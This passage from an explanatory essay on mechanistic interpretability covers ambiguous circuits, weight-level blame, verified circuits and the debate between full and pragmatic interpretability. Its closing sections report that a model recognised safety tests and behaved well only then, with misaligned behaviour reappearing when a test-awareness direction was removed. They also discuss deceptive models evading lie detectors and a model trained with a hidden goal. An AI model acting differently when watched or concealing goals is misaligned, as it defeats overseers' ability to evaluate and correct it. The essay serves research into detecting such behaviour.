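v₄ = v₅ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0

v₆ = 0

The components v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. Each circuit in the table gives the same output as the full network.

| Circuit | What an engineer could still remove |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | No single component, but v₂ and v₃ together |
| v₂, v₄ | Nothing, although a smaller circuit exists |
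| v₁ | Nothing, and no circuit is smaller |

Someone who removes components one at a time could stop at the first circuit and believe all three components are needed. The other two circuits have no component in common, yet each fully accounts for the output.

Complexity results describe the worst case. They mean that a method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit will be slow on some networks, but those may not be the networks that training produces. Programs called SAT solvers handle many practical NP-complete problems well, and Adolfi and colleagues show that several of the problems they study can be translated into a form these solvers can use. An engineer may also accept a circuit twice as large as necessary.

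Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Much of that evidence is that existing methods have failed, which could have other explanations. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proved a similar result earlier for a model of circuits in the brain, and it also concerns the general problem. Developers can also change training to make circuits smaller, as OpenAI did with its sparse models, but this takes much more compute.

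### More than one cause for the same failure

Finding a small set of weights may not identify a unique cause. Take a ReLU neuron that multiplies its input x by 2 and passes the result on with a weight of 3. For positive x, its contribution is

3 · ReLU(2x) = 6x

A neuron that multiplies its input x by a first weight of 2 and a second weight of 3 contributes 6x, the same as a neuron with weights 1 and 6. If the right answer is 5x, the output is 20% too large. The engineer can correct it for every x by lowering either the second weight to 2.5 or the first to 1⅔, so no test of the output can show which weight was wrong. Training doesn't settle the question either, because it sets no intended value for any single weight.

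Here the engineer can say that the product of the two weights is too large, without blaming either one. The same approach works for an attention head, whose contribution depends on the product of two matrices.

The behaviour of the rest of the network can sometimes help to decide between two repairs that look equally good for one failure. If the neuron also feeds another output that is 20% too large as well, lowering the first weight corrects both outputs, but if the other output is right, lowering that weight would make it wrong.

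The problem is worse when whole circuits can replace one another. In a 2025 study described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the usual standards. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that each passed causal tests. The number of acceptable explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

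Those networks were small enough for an exhaustive search. To look for the same problem in language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task. A model reads five random words, a target word and ten more random words. It then reads the first five again and has to produce the target. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common words, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of the five models, which produced 75 circuits.

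The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different edges, but further tests gave no reliable evidence that the models copied rare words by a separate mechanism. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. ACDC also returned different circuits when the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same band.

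These tests could detect separate mechanisms where they existed. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They first checked that the two rules relied on different components, then found that the circuits differed in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave results much like those for copying.

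An engineer could easily draw the wrong conclusion from such circuits. If a model copies common product names correctly but makes mistakes with rare ones, she might extract a circuit for each group and blame the edges that differ. But the circuits may differ only because of the order in which ACDC removed edges. The three searches that repaired the same small Qwen model in three different ways raise a similar doubt about whether any one repair identifies the cause. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search, keeping the edges that most runs select, and testing each circuit on the other group of inputs.

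They also found that a common way of testing circuits can greatly overstate their accuracy. The test keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those ACDC had removed, and this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

These findings come from simple tasks and models with at most 1.4 billion weights. The circuits are also made up of whole heads and MLP blocks, so the findings don't rule out different mechanisms inside a single component. It remains an open question whether using smaller units, such as features, would make the explanations less ambiguous.

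### Inputs that nobody can list

Suppose an engineer has found one circuit and is confident that it explains the failures she has seen. Her explanation should also predict what the model does on new inputs, but there are far too many to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines the related question of how much of its input a system can do without. The answer can depend on which inputs are tested. One example is a program that recognises handwritten digits. It divides each image into 16 blocks and gives each block one of four values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce all the program's predictions, but 15 were needed across all 4.3 billion possible combinations of values.

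Each of the four additional blocks mattered for at least one pair of inputs. For instance, two inputs that differed only in the top-left block received different predictions. Testing on the 510 images had not revealed this. Most of the 4.3 billion combinations probably don't look like digits, so 11 blocks might be enough in everyday use. They aren't enough if the program has to work on anything a user can submit.

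Simas could check all the combinations because the program was based on a decision tree, which sorts the inputs into groups that each receive one prediction. Simas could therefore compare the groups instead of running every input. A transformer doesn't come with such a list of groups, and Simas proves that checking whether a system can do without even one input is hard in general.

Hadad and colleagues adapted another kind of proof to circuits. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verification program then calculates an upper limit on how far their output scores can differ for any image within a small distance of the original. If the limit is below a chosen tolerance, the circuit's scores stay within that tolerance of the network's for every image in that region.

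They compared this method with ordinary testing on sample images. Both methods removed components one at a time.

| Images | Search time, samples | Search time, proof | Circuit size, samples | Circuit size, proof | Sample-based circuits that held throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
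| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the circuits found by proof held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger than those found with samples. Most of the circuits found with samples failed somewhere in the region, although they had passed their tests. Other circuits that researchers have checked only on examples may fail in the same way.

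Hadad and colleagues can also guarantee that no group of components can be removed from a circuit without breaking it, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Checking the circuit over a range of inputs and a whole range of values for the components left out can ensure this.

The search is slow even for these small image networks, taking about 50 minutes for CIFAR-10 instead of a fraction of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't yet handle the most advanced models, although they expect the programs to improve. The proofs also cover only small regions around particular images. The corresponding region for a sentence is less clear, because adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

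### Should researchers still aim for a complete explanation?

Researchers disagree about whether these obstacles justify giving up on complete explanations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for interpretability in an April 2025 essay. A reader's notes on it, *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, summarise two of his concerns. If nobody knows why a model acts as it does, a model that deceives people or seeks power might show no detectable signs of it. A lack of transparency also keeps AI out of some uses in finance and healthcare, where the law requires an explanation.

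Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of sparse transformers, has defended the goal of full understanding as his personal view, with debugging as a central example. The checkout program shows why debugging is a good argument for understanding. The engineer who has read the discount rule and the faulty line knows her correction will work for baskets she hasn't tested. If she had only tried changes until the total came out right, she would have much less reason to trust the result.

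Full understanding of a large model is harder to define. Nobody could keep in mind everything such a model has learned from its training text. A more modest goal is to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, a person would have to rule out that some other part of the model changes the result. Backup components make this difficult in practice as well as in theory.

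In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and its reasons included superposition and self-repair. It also noted that current models work through long interactions and use software tools, which makes their behaviour harder to explain, and it saw no sign that sparse models would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

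The team now tries to measure progress by whether a method helps with a specific task, partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It mainly measured then how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations using few directions. Those scores improved, but the team couldn't tell from them what the autoencoders were good for. It expected classifiers built on these directions to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

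DeepMind's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. The researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test, and the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, used the same example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

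This is good evidence that a partial understanding can be useful. But steering can also affect other behaviour, so 8% may not be the model's true rate. DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. A fuller account of how the model recognises tests might establish the true rate, so the example also gives some support to those who want deeper explanations.

The DeepMind team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda, however, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field he once hoped for is probably dead.

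*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older online essay, argues that the goals of interpretability, especially protection against deceptive models, are probably easier to achieve without it. The Claude example is at least partial evidence against this. The behavioural tests had stopped working because the model recognised them, and a simple intervention on its activations revealed behaviour the tests had missed.

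People who want a deeper understanding of models have also criticised the pragmatic approach. In a personal blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Yogesh warns that a tool meant to describe a model's thoughts in words may invent them. DeepMind acknowledges this kind of problem, giving the example of a lie detector that performs perfectly on a test because it recognises open admissions of lying, but would miss a model that deceives more carefully.

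But a task can also test understanding directly. DeepMind suggests asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, and then trying that change. The engineer tested her explanation of the refund chatbot's false promises similarly. Even if the prediction were correct, researchers still wouldn't know from it which weights produced the behaviour.

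The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a person needs to know before relying on a model. Amodei sees the danger in failures that leave no visible sign. DeepMind expects incomplete evidence from inside the model to help with such failures, while the older critique implies that other protections are needed. Experiments with deliberately hidden faults could test these expectations. In one that DeepMind cites, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Giving some teams access to the weights and others only to the model's answers would show how much access to the weights helps.
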